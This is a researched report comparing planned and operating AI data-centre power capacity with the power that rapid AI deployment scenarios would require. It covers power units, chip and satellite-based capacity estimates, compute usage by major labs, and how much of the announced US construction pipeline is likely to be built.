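# Planned AI data-centre power and the power a rapid deployment of transformative AI would need

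## What is being compared, and in what units?

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence. Companies usually measure its size by the electric power it can draw, since power limits how many chips a site can run and often determines where a company can build. Planned sites now total tens of gigawatts. Some forecasters expect AI to take over much of the world's paid work within years, and that work would have to run on chips in these buildings. If AI could do a tenth of the world's paid work in 2030, would there be enough powered chips to run it?

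Developers announce data-centre capacity in gigawatts, energy agencies forecast electricity use in terawatt-hours, chip makers count chips and economists count jobs. Comparing these figures requires converting them to a common unit, and a careless conversion can change the answer by a factor of two or more.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. A site that drew 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). The city of Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year, or roughly 1 GW on average, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI.

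Few sites draw their maximum all year. The general conversion therefore needs a third number, the load factor, which is the average power a site draws over a year divided by the maximum it can draw by design:

energy (TWh per year) = power (GW) × 8.76 × load factor

Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the latest International Energy Agency (IEA) outlook counts 120 GW of data centres of all types worldwide and expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade. The same outlook forecasts that data centres will use 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Running continuously, 240 GW would use about 2,100 TWh a year, so the two forecasts together imply an average draw of about 48% of capacity. Dividing 1,000 TWh by the 8,760 hours in a year gives that average draw, 114 GW, and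 treating it as capacity would understate what the agency expects companies to have built by more than half.

### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity from the grid enters a data centre through a substation. Some sites generate their own power, with or without a grid connection. Part of the electricity runs the cooling, a little runs the lighting, some is lost as heat in the power equipment, and the rest reaches the computers. In a modern AI site, liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and carries their heat to a water circuit, and chillers or cooling towers release it outdoors.

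Facility power is the most electricity the whole site is designed to draw, including cooling and electrical losses. IT power is the part that reaches the servers, chips and network equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity used by the whole facility divided by the electricity used by its IT equipment. A PUE of 1.4 means that for every watt the IT equipment uses, the site uses another 0.4 watts for cooling and other overhead.

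PUE normally refers to energy over a period such as a year. Converting capacity requires the ratio at full load, which tends to be higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls this the peak PUE and assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators unless there is evidence for a different value. Google's ordinary PUE averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025. Applying that figure to the capacity of a new site would probably overstate how much computing the site can hold.

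Take a site with 1 GW of facility power. Epoch AI has worked out the overheads for servers built around Nvidia's GB200, a recent AI chip package, and they apply one after another:

- Dividing 1,000 MW by a peak PUE of 1.4 leaves 714 MW of IT power.
- Network switches and management computers take a share of that. Dividing by 1.14 leaves 627 MW for the AI servers.
- Inside the servers, ordinary processors, memory and internal links need power as well. Dividing by 1.53 leaves 410 MW for the AI chips themselves.

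About 41% of the site's power reaches the chips that do most of the AI calculation. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the share would be 48%. These overheads come largely from Nvidia's specifications and reference designs, and real sites will differ, particularly in how they are cooled.

An announcement of "1 GW" can mean facility power or IT power, and companies do not always say which. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site with 1 GW of IT power needs 1.4 GW of facility power. Together, the 96 AI sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power.

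### Why published load factors disagree

Load factor causes more confusion than PUE because people use the term for several different ratios. The entry *load factor* (1973) in Electropedia, the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, warns against using the term without naming the demand and the period it relates to. Data-centre figures often omit both.

Utilities usually calculate load factor by dividing a customer's average demand by the highest demand that customer actually reached. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 80–90% for data centres and 30–40% for homes. The data-centre company CloudHQ funded the study, which argues that steady loads can help hold down other customers' rates, but its definition of load factor is standard. That definition leaves out any capacity a site never uses. If our 1 GW site averages 510 MW and never draws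 more than 600 MW, its load factor is 85% by the utility's measure, but its average demand is 51% of the capacity the owner built.

Figures from Texas are much lower. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues compared each site's daily peak with the size of its permitted grid connection. The average was about 20% for the first 1,000 days of operation and rose to 30% after five and a half years. Those results come from sites with at least four and a half years of records, so the sites predate most of the AI boom. Even the wider sample of 54 sites included 13 cryptocurrency mines and only six large AI centres. The figures show that a site can use far less power than its grid connection allows, but they are a poor guide to how much a new AI site will use.

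Epoch AI estimates that AI sites' average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, with idle time and maintenance accounting for the rest. This range is a share of the capacity the owner built, which is the right denominator for comparing power with work. At 60–80%, the 1 GW site would use 5.3–7.0 TWh a year.

### Computing capacity and what it produces

Gigawatts measure the power that goes into a data centre. To measure the computing, analysts convert different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies bought in large numbers from 2023. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is the maximum number of 8-bit calculations it can perform per second, divided by the H100's maximum of about 1.98 quadrillion.

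The same power can support quite different amounts of computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, holds about 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 MW of IT power, and that the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, holds about 818,000 on 1,037 MW. Abilene therefore has over 50% more computing capacity per megawatt. At those rates, the 714 MW of IT power in our example would support between about 560,000 and 880,000 H100-equivalents.

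Companies use this capacity mainly for training and inference. Training makes a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it handles a very large body of examples well. Inference is running the trained model to do work. Language models read and write text as a sequence of tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A 1,500-word report is therefore about 2,000 tokens of output, but the model may read and write many times that number while producing it.

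Leading AI developers use computing for inference, research and training, all of which are listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Only inference does the work of employees, so a count of all AI chips overstates how many are available for paid work, though a company can move many of its chips between uses.

Uptime Institute's *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* (2026) reports that clusters that train models often run near their maximum power for long periods, while the load from inference varies more, as it does in ordinary computing. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* notes that AI agents, programs that break a task into many steps and call a model at each one, use ordinary processors, storage and databases as well as AI chips. The overheads in the 1 GW example may therefore be too low if agents do most of the work. The H100-equivalent is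 also a weaker measure for inference because it is based on 8-bit arithmetic, which suits training, whereas inference often uses simpler number formats in which chips may rank differently.

### Transformative AI and the three deployment cases

Transformative AI is AI that can do enough of people's paid work to change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Deployment is how much of that work AI actually does. A shortage of chips or power could hold deployment back long after AI is able to do the work.

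A rapid deployment is one that reaches a stated amount of AI work within about five years. The threshold is a choice, and one reason for it is how long construction takes. Rosenberg and colleagues gathered reports from developers that, in Texas, planning and permits take four to six years and construction takes another one and a half to two and a half. Some projects go much faster, but if AI work grew to a large share of the economy in five years, most of the capacity to run it would still have to come from sites that companies are already building or planning. In a deployment spread over twenty years, companies could respond to demand as it appeared, and today's plans would matter much less.

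The unit of work is the worker-equivalent, which is the amount of AI output that matches what one person produces in a working year, on tasks the AI can do. It measures output rather than hours, so a system that works through the night and finishes three people's work counts as three. The three deployment cases each use a fixed amount of work. In the smallest, AI automates research first and does the work of 10 million people. In the other two, it does the work of 350 million people, about a tenth of the world's workers, and 1.75 billion, about half.

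Official figures support those proportions. The UN's International Labour Organization projects that 186 million people will be unemployed in 2026, a rate of 4.9% (UN News, 2026). That implies a labour force of about 3.8 billion, of whom 3.6 billion have work.

| Deployment case | Share of the world's employed people | Average power at 100 watts per worker-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million worker-equivalents | 0.3% | 1 GW |
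| 350 million | 9.7% | 35 GW |
| 1.75 billion | 48% | 175 GW |

The last column uses 100 watts as a round number to show the arithmetic, not as an estimate. The real figure depends on the model, the chip and the task, and is among the most uncertain quantities in the comparison. At 1,000 watts, every entry in the column would be ten times as large.

### Capacity available and capacity required

For any given year the comparison comes down to two quantities, both in gigawatts of facility power:

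capacity available = facility power of AI sites in operation × share used for inference

capacity required = worker-equivalents × average power per worker-equivalent ÷ load factor

The second line includes the load factor because a site needs enough capacity to cover busy hours and repairs as well as average demand. At 100 watts per worker-equivalent, the 350 million case needs 35 GW on average, or 50 GW of capacity at a load factor of 70%.

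This report describes its results using two terms that people often confuse, "saturated" and "lagging". Existing capacity is saturated if it is fully in use, so that extra demand leads to queues, usage limits and higher prices. Planned capacity is lagging if, in a given year, it would be smaller than a stated deployment case needs. Saturation could in principle be observed now, but a claim that planned capacity is lagging is a conditional claim about the future, and it is meaningless unless it specifies the year and the deployment case.

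In early 2026 results quoted by Mytton, Amazon called its Trainium2 AI chip "largely sold out" and Trainium3, which had only begun to ship, "nearly fully subscribed". This is a sign of saturation, though sellers have reasons to present demand as strong, and customers may leave reserved chips idle for part of the day. Even if every chip in the world had a buyer, we still wouldn't know whether the capacity planned for 2030 is too small.

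A hypothetical example shows the difference between saturated capacity and inadequate plans. Suppose that 15 GW is available for inference today, that customers use all of it and have a waiting list, and that construction will raise the figure to 60 GW by 2030. Capacity is saturated today, but on the assumptions above, the planned 60 GW would exceed the 50 GW needed in the 350 million case and fall far short of the 250 GW needed in the 1.75 billion case.

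Suppose instead that a third of today's 15 GW is idle, because AI cannot yet do enough useful work or because firms are slow to adopt it. Prices fall, and developers cut their plans to 30 GW for 2030. If AI then became able to do a tenth of the world's paid work by 2030, the plans would be 20 GW short, partly because idle chips a few years earlier had led developers to cut them.

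## How much AI data-centre power is running now?

AI companies rarely disclose how much electricity their data centres can draw, so analysts infer it. Some count the chips sold by manufacturers, others count buildings in satellite images, and others start from the electricity that all data centres use. Published totals range from 2.3 GW to 65 GW, mostly because they count different things. The best-supported figure for late 2026 is about 44 GW of facility power for AI worldwide, with a margin of error from 26 to 68 GW, although the top of that range looks unlikely.

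### Counting chips

Epoch AI estimates that it would take about 30 GW of facility power to run every AI chip that the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how many chips of each type each manufacturer sold. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI divides revenue from AI chips by average prices. Google orders its own chips through another chip company, Broadcom, so there the starting point is Broadcom's AI revenue. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates.
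2. Multiply each number by the chip's thermal design power, which is roughly the most electricity the chip can draw continuously.
3. Multiply the result by 2.5 to cover the servers, networks, cooling and electrical losses around the chips.

The first step can produce large errors when a manufacturer discloses little. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. In February 2026, Amazon announced that the number was 1.4 million, and Epoch AI has since adopted that figure. At about 871 watts of IT power per chip, the error was nearly 1 GW. Estimates for Nvidia, whose chips provide about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, are more reliable because the company has disclosed shipments of its recent generations.

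The overhead factor of 2.5 comes from one recent design, a server that holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Dividing 30 GW by 2.5 leaves 12 GW for the chips alone, in line with the "over 10 GW" in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The table shows how much power those chips would need with different servers and cooling overheads. It uses Epoch AI's figures for IT power per chip and Nvidia's 700-watt rating for the older, Hopper-generation H100.

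| Server | Peak PUE | Facility watts per chip watt | Facility power for 12 GW of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB200) | 1.2 | 2.1 | 25 GW |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 1.4 | 2.4 | 29 GW |
| Hopper (H100) | 1.2 | 2.5 | 30 GW |
| Hopper (H100) | 1.4 | 2.9 | 35 GW |

At the end of 2025, companies were running both Hopper and Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.5 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip. A world fleet with that mix would need 27–32 GW. The lower half of that range is more likely, because Epoch AI found that the five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time, and their buildings tend to have low power overheads. The documentation for Epoch AI's chip database gives a site's total power draw as "roughly twice" that of its chips, which would mean 24 GW. An estimate of 30 GW is therefore reasonable, though perhaps slightly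 high.

The 30 GW is also the power that all those chips would need if they ran at full power at once, and some were not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two. Reducing the 30 GW in proportion gives 24 GW or 18 GW. Both are slight underestimates, because the chips not yet running were the newest and needed less power for the same computing.

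CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. That makes the shorter delay seem more likely, but Nvidia can record a sale when a server manufacturer receives the chips, well before they reach a data centre.

Epoch AI subtracts nothing for retired chips, but this matters less. The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, so chips from earlier years made up only about a third of it. If owners had scrapped a tenth of those older chips, the total would fall by 1–2 GW.

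### Counting buildings

Satellite images show what companies have built. They add to sales figures, which don't show where chips went or whether anyone has plugged them in. Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports and permits, and some by searching satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked for freshly cleared land there and recognised buildings like the ones Amazon had put up in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, all visible from above.

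The cooling units are the best clue to a data centre's power, because almost all the electricity the building uses leaves it as heat. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It divides the total by a factor that allows for heat from sources other than the computers, which gives IT power, and multiplies that by the peak PUE to get facility power. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit for the building corresponds to about 212 MW.

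Other evidence helps to catch mistakes. Air-quality permits list backup generators and gas turbines, and when a company reveals how many chips a site holds, Epoch AI can multiply that number by the power each chip needs in its server. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Misreading an image can still cause errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Some standard Amazon buildings have no visible outdoor cooling. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of a site's IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

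By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites, three more than in the edition quoted earlier, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. The largest is SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI) Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Such figures go out of date within weeks. Early in November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at 946 MW of IT power, behind Amazon's site in New Carlisle. By the end of the month, the estimate was 1,246 MW.

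Epoch AI's database mostly includes sites that opened in 2024 or later and will eventually have at least 100 MW of IT power, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the database held 46% of the world's running AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database started in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15% of the capacity delivered by then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records 86 sites and 44% by September 2026. Much of the increase in the database's total therefore comes from Epoch AI documenting more sites, so it is a poor measure of how fast companies are building.

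Dividing 20.4 GW by 46% gives about 44 GW worldwide, and the confidence interval gives a range of 26–68 GW. The calculation assumes that the missing sites use as much power per unit of computing as the listed ones. They probably use more, since many are older and smaller, which would raise the total. The chip count and the site count are also not fully independent, because Epoch AI calculates the 46% using a world total estimated from its chip-sales data.

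Growth since 2025 offers a rough check on the site-based figure of 44 GW. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the power requirements of data centres have been roughly doubling every year. If 18–24 GW of AI capacity was running at the end of 2025, that growth rate would have brought it to 34–45 GW eleven months later. The site-based figure is near the top of that range.

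The IEA also uses satellite images to follow 93 large sites that it calls "AI factories". Tom's Hardware reports that their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years. Asianet Newsable describes the 17 GW figure, for September 2026, as "inferred potential capacity", so it reflects how much power the equipment on site could support rather than measured use. Press accounts do not specify whether it means IT power or facility power. Either way, it is close to Epoch AI's totals, which gives some confidence in the estimates for the large sites that both organisations can see.

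The almost tenfold growth in two years is a poor measure of growth in AI capacity as a whole. Hardly any of these sites existed two years ago, while many AI chips were already running in ordinary data centres that the IEA does not include among the 93. The IEA's earlier summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reported that the capacity of AI factories had more than tripled in 18 months, possibly a slower pace. Construction may have sped up since then, or the IEA may have added sites to its list.

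### Starting from electricity use

The IEA estimates that all the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. That is an average draw of 55 GW, just under half of the 120 GW of capacity the IEA counts.

That comparison mixes two dates, because the 120 GW figure is from November 2026. Electricity use rose by 17% in 2025. If it rose by 17% again in 2026, the average draw would now be about 65 GW, or 54% of capacity. Both percentages of capacity are below the 60–80% that Epoch AI gives for AI sites. Ordinary data centres often keep a lot of capacity in reserve, and a new building may take months to fill with servers.

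Much of the 485 TWh figure comes from modelling. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish news report on the IEA's latest outlook, explains that the agency relied on worldwide shipments of AI servers and on satellite images because the industry discloses so little. Estimates that start from electricity use therefore share some of the uncertainties of counting chips and buildings.

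The total can serve as a check on the other estimates, but it can't give AI capacity on its own because it also includes everything else that data centres do, from email to banking. If AI capacity doubled during 2025 to reach 18–24 GW, it averaged 13–17 GW over the year. At a load of 60–80%, AI would have used about 70–120 TWh, or 14–25% of all data-centre electricity. Ordinary computing would then have used the remaining 365–415 TWh, an average draw of 42–47 GW.

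Those numbers make the top of the 26–68 GW range hard to believe. If AI accounted for 68 GW of the world's 120 GW of capacity today, ordinary data centres would have the other 52 GW and would need to run at 80–90% of that capacity all year. If AI accounted for 44 GW, ordinary data centres would have 76 GW and would run at 55–62%, which is much more plausible.

### Published totals that seem to clash

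The consulting firm McKinsey's figure of 44 GW for AI in 2025 matches the estimate above for late 2026, but Epoch AI's chip count for 2025 gives only 30 GW sold and 18–24 GW running. At a load of 60–80%, 44 GW of AI capacity would have used 230–310 TWh, about half to two-thirds of the electricity used by all the world's data centres. The figure is therefore more plausible as an estimate of demand, or as one that defines AI broadly, than as a count of AI chips in operation. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for telecommunications, expected AI data centres to need about 21 GW in 2025, which is within Epoch AI's range for chips running.

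At the other extreme, Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) puts "AI-focused" capacity at 2.3 GW in July 2026. The firm adds up capacity from 14 detailed company trackers and a group of 38 smaller cloud operators and national projects. The figure cannot cover all AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 3.3 GW available seven months earlier. The firm's announcement does not define "AI-focused", which may refer only to specialised buildings or to certain kinds of operator. The definition matters because the firm's headline forecast, a 66-fold increase by 2030, depends on this low starting point.

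Two totals from the energy data company Cleanview for American data centres of all types are even harder to reconcile. In January 2026 a Reuters column cited Cleanview's figure of just under 15 GW in operation, and by November its figure was 65 GW. Companies cannot have built 50 GW in ten months. The IEA's 93 AI factories, which are among the industry's largest construction projects, added about 15 GW worldwide in two years, and all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need only about 30 GW. Almost all of the increase must be because Cleanview changed what it counts or found more sites.

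The later figure, 65 GW, is more believable. According to the IEA, China, the United States and the European Union together have about 96 GW of data-centre capacity, 80% of the world's total. A US total of 65 GW would be about two-thirds of that 96 GW, which is high but possible if the two organisations define capacity differently. A US total of 15 GW would leave more than 80 GW for China and the EU.

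### Who uses the capacity

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google and Meta own many chips but split them between their AI labs and other parts of the business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using for all purposes at the end of 2025. The last column compares each estimate with the 16 million H100-equivalents that were running, assuming installation took one quarter.

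| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

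Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the total. If installation took two quarters and only 12 million were running, the five used about half of those running.

The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company has disclosed its power, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely mean IT power, in which case the buildings would have needed 2.3–2.7 GW in total at the end of 2025. To convert power to computing, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling. The mix matters a lot because a megawatt of IT power can run about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to match 1,210 H100s. A separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud computing spending, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, 6% lower than the power-based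 estimate.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. Its 1.4 GW figure comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet its power in the memo is about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the company's computing capacity goes to its AI laboratories. Google has said that about half of its computing capacity for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models.

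Since then OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent laboratories, have grown faster than the industry. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. Scaling up the IT power of the 99 tracked sites in the same way as before gives about 34 GW worldwide by then. The two companies would have around a third of that total, up from less than a fifth a year earlier.

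The rest of the world's AI capacity has many uses. Smaller developers train and run their own language models, and other companies run models that anyone can download. Some capacity generates images and sound or supports work in biology and robotics. A large part runs recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on services such as Instagram. Outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025 Meta split its chips about equally between recommender systems and its most advanced AI work.

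Only the share that goes to inference is available for paid work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and development in 2025, after giving more than half to development in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. Most development work goes into experiments and models that the companies never release. According to a chart in Ostrovsky's overview, final training of finished models made up less than a quarter of the computing that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, used for research and development. If the same was true of OpenAI in 2025, about half of its computing went to inference, less than an eighth to final training and more than three-eighths to other development.

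There is no similar breakdown for the whole world, but it can be roughly estimated. If all five laboratories had used half of their capacity for inference, they would have used about 3 million H100-equivalents for it at the end of 2025, or 19% of the 16 million in operation. This is equivalent to between 4 and 5 GW of the 24 GW of facility power. Cloud companies that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers may have used up to another 5% of world capacity. Much of the remaining capacity was also used for inference, but this includes models that do not replace employees, such as those that pick advertisements.

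## How much of the announced capacity is being built?

Developers have announced more than 500 GW of new data centres in the United States, over ten times the AI capacity now running worldwide. In November 2026 they had 58 GW under construction. They will probably finish between a quarter and a third of the announced total by 2032, but that share depends heavily on which announcements an analyst counts. Most available figures cover only the United States and include data centres of every kind.

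### From announcement to full power

A data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data-centre forecasts. The table lists the usual stages, though developers often work on several at once.

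| Stage | Evidence that a project has reached it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Press release or non-binding letter of intent | The developer may have no land, money or customer |
| Land | Purchase, long lease or exclusivity agreement | Local officials may refuse to rezone the land |
| Permits | Construction approval, and an air permit if the site will burn gas | Objections may force hearings or a redesign |
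| Power contract | Signed grid connection agreement, or purchase of on-site generation | Grid works or a gas pipeline may run late |
| Equipment orders | Deposits on transformers, switchgear and cooling units | Suppliers may deliver late |
| Foundations and steel | Satellite images of the building going up | Fitting out may take longer than the frame |
| First power | Finished roof with cooling and electrical equipment in place | Most of the site may still be unfinished |
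| Full power | Cooling and electrical equipment for every building | The owner may still be waiting for chips |

Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a power source and permits. Equipment orders are also good evidence because they cost money. Buyers of on-site generation now commonly pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue.

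Analysts often have to piece together evidence of construction from public records. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) describes how Cleanview linked a planned 7.5 GW gas plant in Texas to Amazon. The plant received air permits in January 2026, and Amazon received construction permits in August. Satellite images then showed that contractors had begun clearing the site named in the air permit, and Amazon confirmed the link.

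Developers' descriptions of their projects are not always reliable. In June 2026, Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reported that Fermi America's website described its Project Matador as under construction, but satellite images had shown no noticeable activity for months. The company had no tenant and could not raise the money to build without one.

Epoch AI and Cleanview define "construction start" differently. Epoch AI uses the first visible land clearing or construction, while Cleanview waits for foundations and steel. Epoch AI assumes that first power comes 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if images show that cooling or power equipment is missing.

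The last two stages can be months or years apart. In March 2025 DataOne, the developer of a New Jersey site for the AI cloud company Nebius, planned to deliver 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The shell went up quickly, but some suppliers delivered late and the mechanical and electrical systems took much longer. In mid-December only about 25 MW had power. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne completed the first 50 MW in January or February 2026, a pace they still consider very fast for the industry.

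Large campuses open one building at a time, so treating a campus as a single project can produce big errors. Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW site in San Marcos, Texas, with 50 MW due in 2026. Some public estimates list all 1.2 GW as due that year, 24 times what the company had promised.

Physical evidence can support useful forecasts for sites that are well advanced. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* predicted that five American sites would reach 1 GW of facility power in 2026. At least two, New Carlisle and Colossus 2, had done so by November 2026, since each had more than 1 GW of IT power alone. Abilene had 824 MW of IT power, which put it at or near 1 GW of facility power.

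### Is a third of the pipeline real?

The best-known estimate comes from Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, who expected companies to build 180 GW, or 32%, of the 565 GW they were planning in the United States. He called the other two-thirds "implausible" (David Goldman, *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*, CNN, August 2026).

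Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects developers to finish 183 GW by 2032 and another 118 GW later. If both figures come from the same 565 GW pipeline, he expects developers to build about a third of it by 2032 and over half eventually. That would be hard to reconcile with calling two-thirds of the pipeline implausible, so between August and September he may have changed either the list of projects or how he sorts them.

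Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft gives some idea of how he built the estimate. It used figures from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, which combines commercial lists of data centres with data on transmission lines and fibre networks. The draft concluded that announced and planned projects could add "as much as 200" GW by 2032. By August he was citing a much larger announced total, but the amount he expected companies to build had hardly changed. The one-third share therefore depends heavily on the size of the announced total.

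Press accounts do not explain how he separates plausible projects from implausible ones. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* describes the 183 GW only as a conservative estimate. In October, EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) reported a similar share without naming who made the estimate. That estimate may be a later version of the same work, so it adds little independent support.

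Other firms disclose more about their tests. Latitude Media's *The data center boom has a newcomer problem* reports that Aurora Energy's analysts narrowed 780 GW of announced projects to the 277 GW that had control of a site, permits or an active request for a grid connection. T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 241 GW at the end of 2025 and judged about 33% of it to be under active development. The research company Aterio counts individual data centres, and CNN's Goldman cites its totals.

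| Analyst | Announced | Passed the test | Share | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 565 GW | 180 GW | 32% | Developers will probably build it |
| Aurora Energy | 780 GW | 277 GW | 36% | Has a site, permits or an active connection request |
| Wood Mackenzie | 241 GW | about 80 GW | 33% | Under active development |
| Aterio | 3,969 centres | 802 centres | 20% | Under construction |

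Three of the four shares are close to a third, but they are shares of different totals and measure different things. Aurora Energy's 277 GW is over three times Wood Mackenzie's 80 GW, partly because Aurora Energy counts projects that have only requested a connection. Many of those projects will fail later, so its 36% is not a completion rate.

Projects can also be sorted by their developers' experience. Newcomers are developing 145 GW of the 277 GW that passed Aurora Energy's test, and another 51 GW belongs to companies whose planned capacity is 10 to 500 times what they currently operate. Wood Mackenzie attributes a smaller share, 39% of its pipeline, to newer developers. Newcomers' schedules deserve more doubt than those of companies that have built many sites. Some newcomers will still succeed, and DataOne was fast by industry standards even though it missed its dates.

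Judging by cancellations alone, much more of the announced capacity would seem to be on track. In *Mapped*, Sergent (2026) found only 45 cancelled projects on Cleanview's list of more than 3,000, plus about 450 with no completion date. But developers have little reason to announce that they have abandoned a project. For example, the first 300 MW of Data City, a planned 5 GW campus, was due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no news of it since the announcement and no sign of work in satellite images, yet a forecast that excludes only formally cancelled projects would still count it.

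The broker Marex (2026) blames the gap between announced and deliverable capacity on real bottlenecks, optimism and deliberate overstatement. Developers also apply in several places at once and then pick the best site, so some of the gap comes from counting the same project more than once.

### Counting foundations and steel

Counting buildings under construction avoids most of these problems. Cleanview's analysts check new satellite images of American data-centre campuses each month and record when foundations and steel appear. Their records go back to 2017 and cover more than 1,300 buildings. They have used the same definition throughout, so the trend in construction starts is more reliable than a comparison of Cleanview's published totals.

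In November 2026 Cleanview counted 58 GW of capacity under construction, nearly as much as the 65 GW already operating. Developers had started building 38 GW in the previous 12 months, twice as much as in the 12 months before. Starts reached a record 11.7 GW in the second quarter of 2026 and fell to 8.4 GW in the third. In October alone, developers started another 4.6 GW.

The fall of 28% between the two quarters looks like a slowdown, but a few buildings can change the picture. Three of the buildings that developers started in October account for 1.63 GW, or 35% of the month's total:

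- 720 MW at Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia, for Anthropic
- 461 MW at Related Digital's campus in Michigan, for Oracle and OpenAI
- 450 MW at Crusoe's campus in Abilene, Texas, for Microsoft
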